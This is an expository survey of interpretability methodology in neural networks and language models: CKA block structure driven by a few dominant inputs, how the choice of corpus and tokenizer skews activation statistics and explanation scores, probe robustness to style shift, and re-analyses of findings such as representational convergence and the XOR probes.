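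In speculative decoding, a small model drafts text for a large one to check, and it drafts better if it can use some of the large model's activations. Goel and colleagues wanted to know which layers' activations to give it. Their heatmap for Qwen3-4B had several transitions and two large compartments in the middle, while Llama-3.1-8B's looked much the same throughout except in the first and last layers. They computed both heatmaps with and without predictable tokens, but only on chat samples from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

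A method that ignores CKA gives some support for the difference between the two models. Choosing three layers by how much information they carry beat the usual fixed choice by 1.6–2.2% in Qwen and trailed it by about 1% in Llama, as one would expect if Llama's layers are more interchangeable. When Goel and colleagues restricted the choice to layers at the boundaries, where CKA transitions are high, the drafts did slightly worse in all eight comparisons that used three layers.

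### How a few images made a block

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) is the most thorough investigation of blocks in CKA heatmaps. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith trained image classifiers of many widths and depths on standard datasets and compared every pair of layers. In the wider and deeper networks, a long run of layers had almost identical representations and appeared as a large bright square, which the researchers called the block structure.

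A block of layers appeared when a network was large relative to its training data, and shrinking the training set made a block appear in smaller networks too. Retraining the same network from a different random start always produced a block, but its size and position varied. Representations inside the block also differed greatly between trained networks, although layers outside it were often similar.

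The explanation begins with another way to write CKA. Let $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ be the variances along the principal components of two layers, and let $u_i$ and $w_j$ be the lists of the inputs' positions along those components, scaled to length 1. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j\lambda_i\mu_j\langle u_i,w_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

Variances enter this formula as products and squares, so a high-variance component has a disproportionately large effect on the result. If one component dominates both layers, CKA mostly measures whether the layers share that component. Nguyen and colleagues found that, inside the blocks, the first principal component held most of the variance and passed almost unchanged from layer to layer. When they removed it from the activations, the blocks nearly vanished.

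In a second paper, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith traced the component to particular images. Most images had small values along it, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. These dominant images all had blue backgrounds in one network, but white backgrounds in another with the same design and a different random initialization. A network trained on microscope images of tissue responded in the same way to clear pink backgrounds.

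The dominant images also had unusually long activation vectors inside the block. To test whether the background was responsible, the researchers took the top left pixel of each dominant image and filled the picture with its colour. These solid-colour images produced even larger activations than the originals. The network that favoured blue backgrounds responded strongly to solid blue and much less to solid white, and the one that favoured white did the reverse.

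They then recomputed the heatmaps without the dominant images. Removing the top 10% eliminated the block in all three trained networks they examined, and in one of them removing 1% was enough.

A made-up case shows how 1% of the inputs can have this much influence. Take 10,000 images, of which 100 have a value of 100 along one direction and the rest have a value of 0. The variance along that direction is $100^2\times0.01\times0.99=99$. Suppose two layers share it but have nothing else in common, and each has another 100 directions with a variance of 1. The shared direction holds only half of each layer's variance, yet CKA is

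$$\frac{99^2}{99^2+100\times1^2}=0.99.$$

Without the 100 images it is 0.

Nguyen and colleagues used an unbiased estimator of the kind behind debiased CKA, so small-sample bias can't explain the result. New images from the same source would probably give the same block, since about the same share would have blue backgrounds. The block is a real property of the network, but it describes how the network treats a small minority of images, and calling it a stage of processing would wrongly extend it to all of them.

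The network doesn't seem to need the block either. In the 2020 paper, deleting some of its layers barely affected accuracy. In the 2022 paper, varying the colours of the training images weakened the block, and penalizing the dominant component during training eliminated the block without reducing accuracy on new images.

### Do language models have the same problem?

Massive activations are probably the equivalent of the blue backgrounds in language models. They too come from a few inputs and can dominate a layer's variance, and they persist through the middle of the network. A linear CKA heatmap that includes them could therefore show a large block in the middle with a smaller region on either side, which a researcher might count as three stages.

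In image networks, the dominant inputs depend on the random initialization, so nobody can predict them before training. They are easier to exclude in language models, where they tend to occur in known places, such as the first token. Nguyen and colleagues removed dominant inputs only from image networks, so we don't know how much of a language model's block structure would remain if its dominant inputs were removed.

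A massive activation may well have inflated the similarities in Goel and colleagues' heatmaps. They cut the tokens into groups of 32 and averaged across groups and conversations, which left only 32 rows per layer, and then used uncorrected CKA. If the first token of each conversation stayed in the data, its massive activation went into the first row, and one enormous row out of 32 could push CKA close to 1 between layers that both contain it. This would produce a heatmap like Llama's, which is uniform except at the two ends. Llama's layers may also be similar even without this effect, as the drafting results suggest. Recomputing the heatmap without the first row would help separate the two explanations.

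*CAST* is probably less affected by extremely long vectors. Its CKA uses a kernel that converts the distance between two vectors into a similarity between 0 and 1, so a vector far longer than the rest gets a similarity near 0 to them instead of an enormous product. *CAST* also takes its activations from just after a normalisation step. This isn't complete protection, since Nguyen and colleagues still found blocks, though weaker ones, with the same type of kernel, and those also disappeared when the dominant images were removed.

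The other counts rely less on first tokens. Shao and colleagues used only the last token of each question, and Haim and McNamee based their boundary on changes in the model's output.

### Layers can change with depth without forming stages

Almost all of this work supports the claim that early, middle and late layers differ. The claim that there are exactly three or four stages is much stronger, because it requires layers to change little within a stage and sharply between stages, with the boundaries staying in the same places when the text changes.

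A heatmap can suggest stages even if the layers change at a steady rate. Suppose a model has 12 layers and the CKA between any two is $0.9^d$, where $d$ is the number of steps between them. Every adjacent pair scores 0.9, so there are no boundaries. But if a researcher asks for three groups and gets layers 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12, the average CKA is 0.84 within groups and 0.67 between neighbouring ones. Those averages look like good evidence for three stages, but a split into two or four groups would also look convincing.

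Goel and colleagues' transition score does better here. It ranges only from 0.24 at the ends of the network to 0.27 in the middle, with no peak to mistake for a boundary. Steady change is therefore a useful null baseline for counting stages, because it has the same overall trend as real layers but no stages.

Real models may have both sharp and gradual changes. Haim and McNamee found that the set of interventions that worked changed sharply across the layers, but the arrangement of activation vectors, which they studied on sets of 1,000 Wikipedia sequences, changed more gradually. Someone who saw only the gradual change might not have proposed two phases.

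Findings about depth can hold up well when the probe set changes. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) ran the same inputs through models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training for a new objective, and measured how much the activations had changed at seven depths. In 189 of 190 ordinary training runs, the change increased towards the output.

The main probe set had 290 mathematical and relational items, which is small and unusual enough to raise doubts. Billa therefore repeated the analysis of one model, BERT-base, with 290 random Wikipedia sentences. For all five training objectives, the seven depths had the same order of change as before.

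The slope of the line relating change to depth did shift with the replacement sentences. It fell from 0.265 to 0.207 for the objective of predicting hidden words and rose from 1.164 to 1.290 for judging whether one sentence follows another. The first shift is about seven times the standard deviation Billa saw between training runs with different random starts (0.008), so it is unlikely to be noise from training. It could come from the different kind of text or from which 290 sentences were drawn, and one replacement set isn't enough to tell which. The check also covers only one model and one training run per objective.

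The order survived because the differences between depths are large. Averaged over objectives and training settings, the seven depths in BERT-base account for about 1%, 3%, 4%, 9%, 18%, 24% and 41% of the total change, so a moderate error in any of these would leave most of the order intact. A count of stages based on the same percentages would be less stable. If a layer had to account for at least 9% of the total to count as "changing", the fourth depth, at 8.7%, would fall just short, and a slightly different set of sentences could move it above the threshold.

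## What changes when the text comes from another domain or is tokenized differently?

A larger probe set from one source reduces sampling error, but it doesn't bring that source any closer to the population the researcher wants to describe. For a simple average, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat\mu-\mu_{\text{target}})^2\right]=\frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}+(\mu_{\text{source}}-\mu_{\text{target}})^2,$$

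where $\sigma^2$ is the variance between observations and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size. More text shrinks only the first term.

Suppose a layer's sparsity is 94% on web pages and 90% on code, and the target is the sparsity on an even mixture of the two, 92%. A researcher who has only web pages will get estimates around 94%. If 100 texts give a standard error of 2 points, a typical 95% interval runs from 90.1% to 97.9%, which includes the target. With 10,000 texts, the standard error falls to 0.2 points and the interval runs from 93.6% to 94.4%, which excludes it. Adding more web pages makes the estimate more precise for web pages but leaves it about 2 points too high for the mixture, so the narrower interval can make the researcher overconfident about the mixture.

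### One neuron with three apparent meanings

To work out what a unit does, researchers often collect the inputs that activate it most and look for a pattern. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT, a 2018 language model, with 624,712 sentences from four datasets. They represented each sentence by one vector of 768 numbers, taken from the final layer at a marker placed before the sentence.

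In Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they showed characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone with only the Quora data could reasonably have called it a song neuron, and another 100,000 Quora questions would probably have strengthened that belief.

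Neuron 221 wasn't unusual, since neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across the four datasets. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons, but in only 4 of the 29 sets of random sentences. Random directions in activation space produced patterns about as often as neurons did (in 27 of 33 sets), so a clear pattern is weak evidence that a neuron represents anything in particular.

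Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Similar sentences get similar vectors, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to come from one cluster and have something in common. The datasets also occupy different regions of the space (a linear classifier could separate most of them easily), so each dataset has a different cluster at the far end of a given direction.

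Some meanings did carry over between datasets. The researchers sorted each dataset into five groups by a neuron's activation, then checked whether a given token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did for 23–30% of neuron–token pairs in any single dataset, and for 1.9% in all four. For most of that 1.9%, the frequency either rose in all four datasets or fell in all four, which would be true of only one pair in eight by chance. BERT therefore seems to have some directions with a stable meaning, but looking at the top ten sentences from one dataset is a poor way to find them.

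### How much the corpus moves explanation scores

Automatic explanations have the same problem, because the explaining model also starts from the texts that activate a feature most. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* compared five sources of variation in the scores of SAE features. It used four corpora (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code), five random draws of ten example texts, two explaining models, three rewordings of each explanation, and three SAE designs.

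There were four scores. For simulation, a language model predicts from the explanation how strongly the feature responds to each text. For detection, it picks out the texts that activate the feature, and for fuzzing it judges whether the right tokens are highlighted. Purity measures whether the feature's strongest activations are reserved for the concept in the explanation. Here is each source's share of the variance, as a percentage, with Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second:

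| Score | Corpus | Draw of texts | Explaining model | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The corpus and the draw together account for 37–88% of the variance, while the SAE design accounts for at most 15%. (The paper's main text gives different figures in places, such as 59% instead of 50% for the draw in simulation on Pythia.) A researcher who compares two SAE designs on one corpus with one draw could easily mistake the effect of the texts for a difference between the designs.

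Averages hide most of these changes. Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora, even though the scores of individual features changed a lot. One feature got nearly identical explanations from all five draws, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

A feature that responds to Python code should score differently on Wikipedia, so a corpus effect isn't necessarily an error. To avoid this problem, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* compares the Pile with C4, treating both as general web text. For simulation, the overlap between the top ten features on each was 0.68 times what chance would give. The exact ratio means little, because with about 190 features, two random top tens share only about half a feature on average. But when the explanations were reworded and the texts stayed the same, the overlap on Apertus was more than 40 times chance, so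 these rankings can be stable when the texts don't change.

I would still hesitate to call the Pile–C4 result a pure corpus effect.

The Pile also contains code and scientific papers, and changing the corpus always changes the example texts too. Scoring the same features on two separate samples of the Pile would show how much of the difference in scores comes only from which texts were sampled.

### Probing classifiers on new styles and new exams

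Probing classifiers have a similar problem, because researchers train them on one set of texts and then apply them to others. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) separated several kinds of change that earlier work had mixed together. They paired each of 500 US medical licensing questions from the MedQA dataset once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. A language model then rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial.

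Classifiers trained on four models' activations from textbook-style questions to tell right answers from wrong ones had an average AUROC of 0.775 on new questions in the same style. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The average fell by 0.095 on the other three styles, by 0.12 on medical questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions. In a separate test, moving to unfamiliar medical specialties lowered AUROC by only 0.031.

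On MedMCQA, the classifiers scored between 0.52 and 0.60, which is close to useless. Question format doesn't explain the low scores, because rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions in the style of MedQA, with the answers unchanged, barely changed the result (0.561 before, 0.559 after). Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how MedMCQA's wrong answers were written, but they reached this by elimination and didn't test it.

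Whether a change of style or a change of corpus causes the larger drop is less certain than the averages suggest. The researchers reported each style's result at the layer that did best on the test questions, but for the other exams they kept the layer chosen on MedQA. Under other rules for choosing the layer, the drop from style ranged from 0.08 to 0.16, and the upper figure is larger than the drop on MMLU. Only the drop on MedMCQA was clearly larger than the drop from style.

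Testing on more MedQA questions would have narrowed the uncertainty in the 0.775 but would not have revealed the problem on MedMCQA. Training classifiers on a mix of all four styles helped more, recovering an average of 0.061 on the three non-textbook styles.

### One sentence, two tokenizers

Suppose that model A's tokenizer splits "The unhappiness began in 1989" into five tokens and model B's splits it into seven. In both models, a unit has an activation of 2 on any piece of a year and 0 on everything else:

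| Row | Model A | Activation | Model B | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | 0 | The | 0 |
| 2 | unhappiness | 0 | un | 0 |
| 3 | began | 0 | happiness | 0 |
| 4 | in | 0 | began | 0 |
| 5 | 1989 | 2 | in | 0 |
| 6 | | | 198 | 2 |
| 7 | | | 9 | 2 |

The word "began" is in row 3 for model A and row 4 for model B. The unit is active on 20% of A's tokens and 29% of B's. Its mean activation is 0.40 in A and 0.57 in B, and its variance (dividing by the number of rows) is 0.64 in A and 0.82 in B. The units respond to the words in the same way, so all these differences come from the tokenizers.

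If word $w$ has $k_w$ tokens with an average activation of $a_w$, the per-token mean is

$$\bar{x}=\frac{\sum_w k_w a_w}{\sum_w k_w}.$$

A word counts once for each token it is split into, so rare words, names and languages that the vocabulary covers poorly count for more. This also changes a layer's measured sparsity, because some types of token activate more units than others. One tokenizer may also add a start-of-text token, which has a massive activation, while another does not.

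The amount of text that a fixed number of tokens covers also depends on the tokenizer. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models on about 100 billion tokens each. Those tokens covered about 100 gigabytes of text with a tokenizer that treats every byte as a token, and 471 gigabytes with the Gemma-2 tokenizer. On similar text, a probe set of 10,000 tokens would cover nearly five times as much with the Gemma-2 tokenizer as with the byte-level one.

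### Why CKA needs matching rows

Because CKA multiplies matching entries of two Gram matrices, each row must represent the same input in both models. For the example sentence, model A's Gram matrix is $5\times5$ and model B's is $7\times7$, so their entries can't be paired.

Cutting B's table to five rows makes the calculation possible, but the result isn't meaningful. Only "The" is matched correctly. The cut table pairs "unhappiness" with "un", "began" with "happiness", "in" with "began", and "1989" with "in", and it no longer includes B's rows for the year.

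The problem can arise within a single model if the text changes. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) added typos and other disturbances to 300 Wikipedia passages and used CKA to compare GPT-2's activations on the original and altered text. They cut every input to 128 tokens, but point out that this only makes the tables of activations the same size and does not restore the correspondence between tokens.

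Character changes and typos gave the lowest CKA, while shuffling the tokens within part of the passage left it fairly high. Misaligned rows could produce much of this difference, because one early typo that adds a token shifts every later row, whereas shuffling 30% of a passage leaves the other 70% of rows in place. The lower scores therefore don't necessarily mean that typos disturb the model's representations more. Chan and colleagues attribute the low scores to both misalignment and changes in the representations, and they left out CKA comparisons between models partly for this reason.

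### What each remedy measures

Comparing two models requires giving both identical raw text and then matching their rows of activations. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) grows a window of tokens in each model until both windows contain the same text, then keeps only the activation at the last token of each window. For example, it would match "1989" in one model with "198" plus "9" in the other. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, extended the method to four models and fully aligned 11,495 of 11,504 chunks of text.

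The last token is a sensible choice because attention at that position has access to the whole window. A model can't identify the year 1989 from "198" until it processes the "9". But the method discards the activations on "un" and "198", so the result describes the model only after it has processed each matched span.

*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) instead matches each token to the first token in the other model that ends at the same character or later. It would match both of model B's tokens, "un" and "happiness", to model A's "unhappiness". This keeps all of B's rows, but words that B splits still count more than once.

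Averaging activations over whole texts removes the need to match tokens. *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (Neerudu, Oota and colleagues, 2023) averaged the activations in each sentence before computing CKA, which gave 100 rows for 100 sentences. CKA then measures whether two models arrange sentences similarly, but gives little information about how they arrange words. Fewer rows also raise the floor of uncorrected CKA. With an effective dimension of 50, the floor would be about 0.33 for 100 sentences, compared with 0.02 for 2,500 separate tokens.

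Text averages match the rows, but they don't remove the tokenizer's weighting, so in the example they would still be 0.40 and 0.57. Averaging within each word and then over words gives 0.40 in both models. Weighting each token by its number of characters also gives both models the same value, 0.32, but "unhappiness" then gets 44% of the total weight.

| Method | Model A | Model B | What it describes |
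|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 0.40 | 0.57 | A typical token |
| Average within words, then over words | 0.40 | 0.40 | A typical word |
| Average weighted by characters | 0.32 | 0.32 | A typical character of text |
| Last token of the text | 2 | 2 | The model's state at the end |

The agreement in the lower rows depends on the unit responding equally to every piece of a year. If model B's unit were active only on the "9", the word average would fall to 0.20 and the character average to 0.08, while the last-token reading would stay at 2.

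Word averages also need word boundaries to coincide with token boundaries, because a token that contains parts of two words can't be assigned to either without a further rule. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) found that 14–25% of word boundaries in Chinese text fall inside a token. In code, at least half of the boundaries after punctuation marks fall inside a token for every tokenizer tested except Gemma's, for which 17% do.

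Character weighting is best suited to quantities that add up across tokens. *ABLE* (2026), for example, divides each token's attribution score (its estimated contribution to an output) evenly among its characters, then adds up the scores for each word. Activations don't add up this way. An activation of 2 on the token "1989" doesn't mean 0.5 for each digit. An average can therefore weight each token's activation by its number of characters, but the activation itself shouldn't be divided among them.

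Last-token readings need no alignment within the text, but they depend heavily on how the text ends. Mishra and colleagues ended their prompt the same way for every style, so that changing the style didn't also change the token they read. *DEPART* (2026), which compares sentences with their translations, rejects last-token readings as unstable on short sentences and averages over tokens instead.

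### The missing tokenization experiments

We know from the arithmetic that tokenization can change these measurements, but there is little direct evidence of how much it does in real models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that, depending on the model, layer and dataset, 30–78% of top-ranked SAE features got more than half of their total activation from 30 tokens. A tokenizer that splits those tokens differently might change such features considerably.

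One way to isolate the effect of tokenization is to split the same text in different ways for a single model. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) does this, but measures task performance. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) comes closer because it measures the distance, at every layer, between the vectors for a word's usual split and those for 50 random splits. It does this for the 1,000 most common English words. But the words are isolated, and many of the splits would be rare in training, so the distances don't show how sparsity or a CKA heatmap would differ between two ordinary tokenizers.

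The 14 *TokSuite* models suit the missing experiment because they have the same architecture, starting weights and number of training tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues compared the models' accuracy on questions with altered spelling, formatting or language. Researchers could run all the models on the same raw text and compute sparsity, variance and CKA both per token and per word. Differences that disappear in the per-word figures would probably come from counting per token. Any that remain could reflect what the models learned or the different amounts of text they saw in training.

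Such a study would need models trained from several random starts, to measure how much the numbers vary when the tokenizer stays the same. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared this variation with the differences between 54 tokenizers, using prediction loss per byte. The differences between tokenizers were larger than those between random starts in every language, but 99.4% of the total variance was between languages. It is unknown whether sparsity, variance and CKA follow the same pattern.

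## Which published findings weakened or failed when re-measured?

Researchers can re-measure a finding by replication or re-analysis. A replication repeats the experiment with new data or models to see whether the result recurs. A re-analysis keeps the original data and models but changes the calculation. A failed replication casts doubt on the result itself, while a re-analysis may reproduce every original number and still change how researchers should interpret them.

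The five cases below offer different kinds of evidence, and none is a clean failed replication. The dispute over whether larger models converge on one representation rests mainly on re-analyses, and the drop in interpretable weights in dense models comes from a study that re-scored its own results. The work on hallucination neurons is a replication, and part of the original claim held. In the exchange about XORs, the main problem was a faulty control, though one loose replication attempt also fell short. The last case is a single test repeated with different random splits.

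The cases also don't show how often findings fail, because people mostly write about a re-measurement when something changes, and nobody has counted the results that held up. This limitation also applies to REEF's cutoffs, the blocks in CKA heatmaps that a few images produced, and circuits that change from one sample to the next.

### Do larger models converge on one representation?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on the same representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Their probe set was 1,024 captioned images from WIT, a dataset built from Wikipedia. Vision models processed the images and language models processed the captions. More capable language models arranged the 1,024 pairs more like the vision models did.

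Gröger and colleagues kept the pairs and most of the procedure, compared 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model, and added null calibration, which counts only the similarity above what random re-pairings of the images and captions produce. It also gives a p-value,

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one}}{K+1},$$

where $K$ is the number of shuffles. With 200 shuffles, the lowest possible value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

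They were correcting for two artefacts, both of which favour large models. The first is that wider models tend to have a higher CKA floor. The widths here ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times that number. For independent random numbers, the floor would rise from 0.16 to 0.89 over that range, though real activations have lower floors.

The second artefact comes from reporting only the best match among all pairs of layers. If the chance scores have mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the expected maximum over $M$ layer pairs is at most about

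$$\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M},$$

where $C$ is a constant. Two models with 2 layers each have 4 layer pairs, and two with 128 layers each have 16,384, so the square root rises from 1.2 to 3.1. In a simulation with unrelated random layers, the highest CKA did go up with the number of layers. The effect is probably weaker in real models, whose neighbouring layers resemble each other and so offer fewer independent chances of a high score.

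After calibration, the correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, both of which use all the distances between inputs at once. It stayed near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbours, which ignores how far apart the inputs are. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are close together but not on the overall geometry. They describe this as refining the original hypothesis, not refuting it.

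Later that year, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argued that the calibration can itself remove a real trend. The CKA floor varies with each layer's effective dimension, so when the shuffled data goes through the same search for the highest score, the threshold follows the layer pair with the highest floor, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. Here is an invented example:

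| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest real score | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Threshold from shuffling | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Calibrated score | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The real similarity rises with size, but the threshold rises faster, so the calibrated score falls. Each calibrated score is still a valid test of whether the two models share anything, but it isn't a good scale for comparing models whose thresholds differ. Mutual nearest neighbours avoids this problem because its chance level is the same for every layer (about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs).

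Shi and colleagues tested the argument on four families of language models. For each family they computed the rank correlation between CKA and model size, averaged over 17 vision models:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56–7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7–30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3–13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
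| Pythia | 0.07–6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed, weakened or reversed the trend in the three families where the highest floor grew at least as fast as the raw score. It barely changed the trend in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster. This fits the argument well, although Shi and colleagues had predicted a drop of at least 0.10 for Pythia and did not find one. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, which can be ordered in just six ways, so even a perfect trend would arise by chance one time in six.

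When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the calibrated CKA trend kept its original direction in all four families. This suggests that the layer search strongly affects the trend. But the LLaMA-1 trend also reversed when they calibrated each layer pair separately before taking the maximum, which they hadn't expected, so the order of calibration and maximization can't fully explain the reversal.

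Even the surviving result about neighbours depends on how researchers prepare the activations. The original procedure clips extreme values before scaling each vector to the same length. After subtracting the average shuffled score, the trends in the middle layers of BLOOMZ were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbours with clipping, but −1.00 and −0.92 with scaling alone. Massive activations are an obvious possible cause, since clipping would shrink them.

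The overlap between models' nearest neighbours also depends on the size of the probe set. With ten neighbours, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 on 256 images to 0.0085 on 16,384. The chance level fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the overlap rose from about twice chance to about 14 times chance. A larger set also contains closer neighbours, so the test compares finer similarities. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set, the overlap stayed fairly stable.

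Gröger and colleagues' result is good evidence that raw CKA scores exaggerated the trend toward convergence, but much weaker evidence that overall geometry doesn't converge. Shi and colleagues consider that question open, and I think their results support this. It remains open partly because 1,024 inputs are few for models this wide, and partly because the original hypothesis was about all distances while much of its evidence came from nearest neighbours.

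### XORs and a classifier that scored below chance

The XOR of two features is true when exactly one of them is true. Suppose a statement comes from either Alice or Bob and may contain the word "not". The XOR of "Alice" and "not" is true for Alice's statements without "not" and Bob's statements with it, and there is no obvious reason a language model would need to track that.

*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024) reported that models seem to let linear probes read the XOR of two arbitrary features, which is true when exactly one of them is true. A linear probe separates activations with a flat boundary. If the activations contain only the two original features, the four combinations of their values sit at the corners of a square. Opposite corners have the same XOR value, so no straight line can separate the true cases from the false ones. The best line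 gets three corners right, for 75% accuracy if the combinations are equally common. In Llama-2-13B, the probes were almost perfect.

The probe set had 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and 1,500 negated ones. Marks recorded 5,120 activations at the final full stop of each, trained the classifiers on 80% of the statements and tested them on the rest.

As a control, Marks shuffled the model's weights, which destroys what it has learned. The classifiers could still tell Alice from Bob, but their accuracy on the XOR was no better than 75%. Oddly, a classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones in the shuffled model scored far below the roughly 50% expected of a useless classifier.

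A discussion in the comments on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* traced this to the way the statements were split. Suppose ten statements mention India, and exactly five are true. If the training set happens to get all five true ones and three false ones, the test set gets two false ones. The classifier learns that statements about India tend to be true, and gets both test statements wrong. Since the whole pool is balanced, any surplus of true statements in training means an equal surplus of false ones in testing:

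$$T_{\text{train}}-F_{\text{train}}=-(T_{\text{test}}-F_{\text{test}}).$$

If two of the ten statements go into the test set, a classifier that always predicts whichever answer was more common in training has an expected accuracy of 5/18, or 28%. The two test statements have the same answer with probability 4/9, and the classifier then gets both wrong. With probability 5/9 there is one of each, and it gets one right. With 1,000 statements about India and the same 80/20 split, its expected accuracy would be about 47%. If the training and test statements were independent draws from an unlimited supply, it would be 50%.

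The negations may have made things worse. "Kaifeng is in Mexico" and "Kaifeng is not in Mexico" share almost all their words but have opposite labels. If the plain and negated statements were split independently, about 80% of test statements had their partner in the training set, and a classifier that relied on place names would have learned the wrong answer for those statements.

Researchers in other fields know this problem. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) describes how holding out examples moves the average labels of the training and test sets in opposite directions, and finds that this can also lead researchers to choose worse model settings. In the India example, testing on one statement at a time would give an accuracy of exactly 0%. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017) reports systematic below-chance results in brain imaging studies in which researchers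 balanced the whole experiment but ignored that balance when splitting the data.

Marks agreed that the two sets weren't independent and repeated the experiment with 10,000 new inputs. Each was a passage of generated text followed by a likely or unlikely next token, then "true" or "false", then "banana" or "shed". Scores far below 50% no longer appeared. The new inputs also differed in content and had no negated pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size. A commenter suggested drawing both sets with replacement from the full pool instead, which removes the forced imbalance but lets some statements appear in both sets.

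The splitting problem lowers scores, so it can't have produced the near-perfect ones in the original XOR result. But it could have lowered the control's scores, which would have exaggerated the difference between the trained and shuffled models.

Other checks limit how far the XOR result extends. One commenter used 100,000 Amazon reviews to test whether the XOR of "Alice" and the review's sentiment could be read from a different, unnamed model. Accuracy was over 90% for each feature but at most 75% for the XOR, which a classifier can reach by computing "Alice or positive". The commenter had low confidence in the result. Another reported that XOR accuracy in the small model Pythia-70M exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training. These are the closest results here to failed replications, but neither check used the original model and statements. They weaken the claim that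 XORs of "arbitrary" features can be read from models more than they weaken the finding in Llama-2-13B.

I think the small pool and the way it was split caused the below-chance scores. The remaining disagreement over XORs is partly about definition, because a classifier's success doesn't show that the model uses the feature.

### Interpretable weights in dense models

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a person can understand what a single weight does. They compared two weight-sparse transformers, trained so that about 98–99% of their weights are zero, with two ordinary "dense" ones. In a first measurement, 12–13% of the dense models' weights appeared interpretable.

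To get such a figure, they set one weight to zero and found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most. Another language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and restored it only where the rule applied. The share of the lost performance that came back is the rule's recovery. They then restored the weight only where the rule did not apply, which gives the inverse. The score is

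$$s=\min(\text{recovery},\,1-\text{inverse}).$$

If restoring the weight where the rule applies brings back 90% of the loss, and restoring it everywhere else brings back 20%, the score is 0.8. A weight counted as interpretable if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half the tokens. For a random rule that applies to a fraction $p$ of tokens, restoring the weight on those tokens is expected to bring back about $p$ of the loss, and restoring it everywhere else about $1-p$, so the rule scores about $p$, which is at most 0.5.

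The probe set was text similar to the model's training data, split into 12 slices. The researchers chose the best rule for each weight on the first slice, then scored it on the second slice and later on the other ten. In the final, "robust" test, a weight counted as interpretable only if its average score over those ten slices passed and was reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would score.

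| Model | Same slice | One new slice | Robust over ten slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The rate of interpretable weights fell in all four models between the single new slice and the robust test, but much further in the dense ones. It fell to about half its earlier value in the sparse models, a sixth in the dense story model and a twelfth in Pythia. Some loss was inevitable, because the rule that scores best out of 100 on one slice will often have done so by chance.

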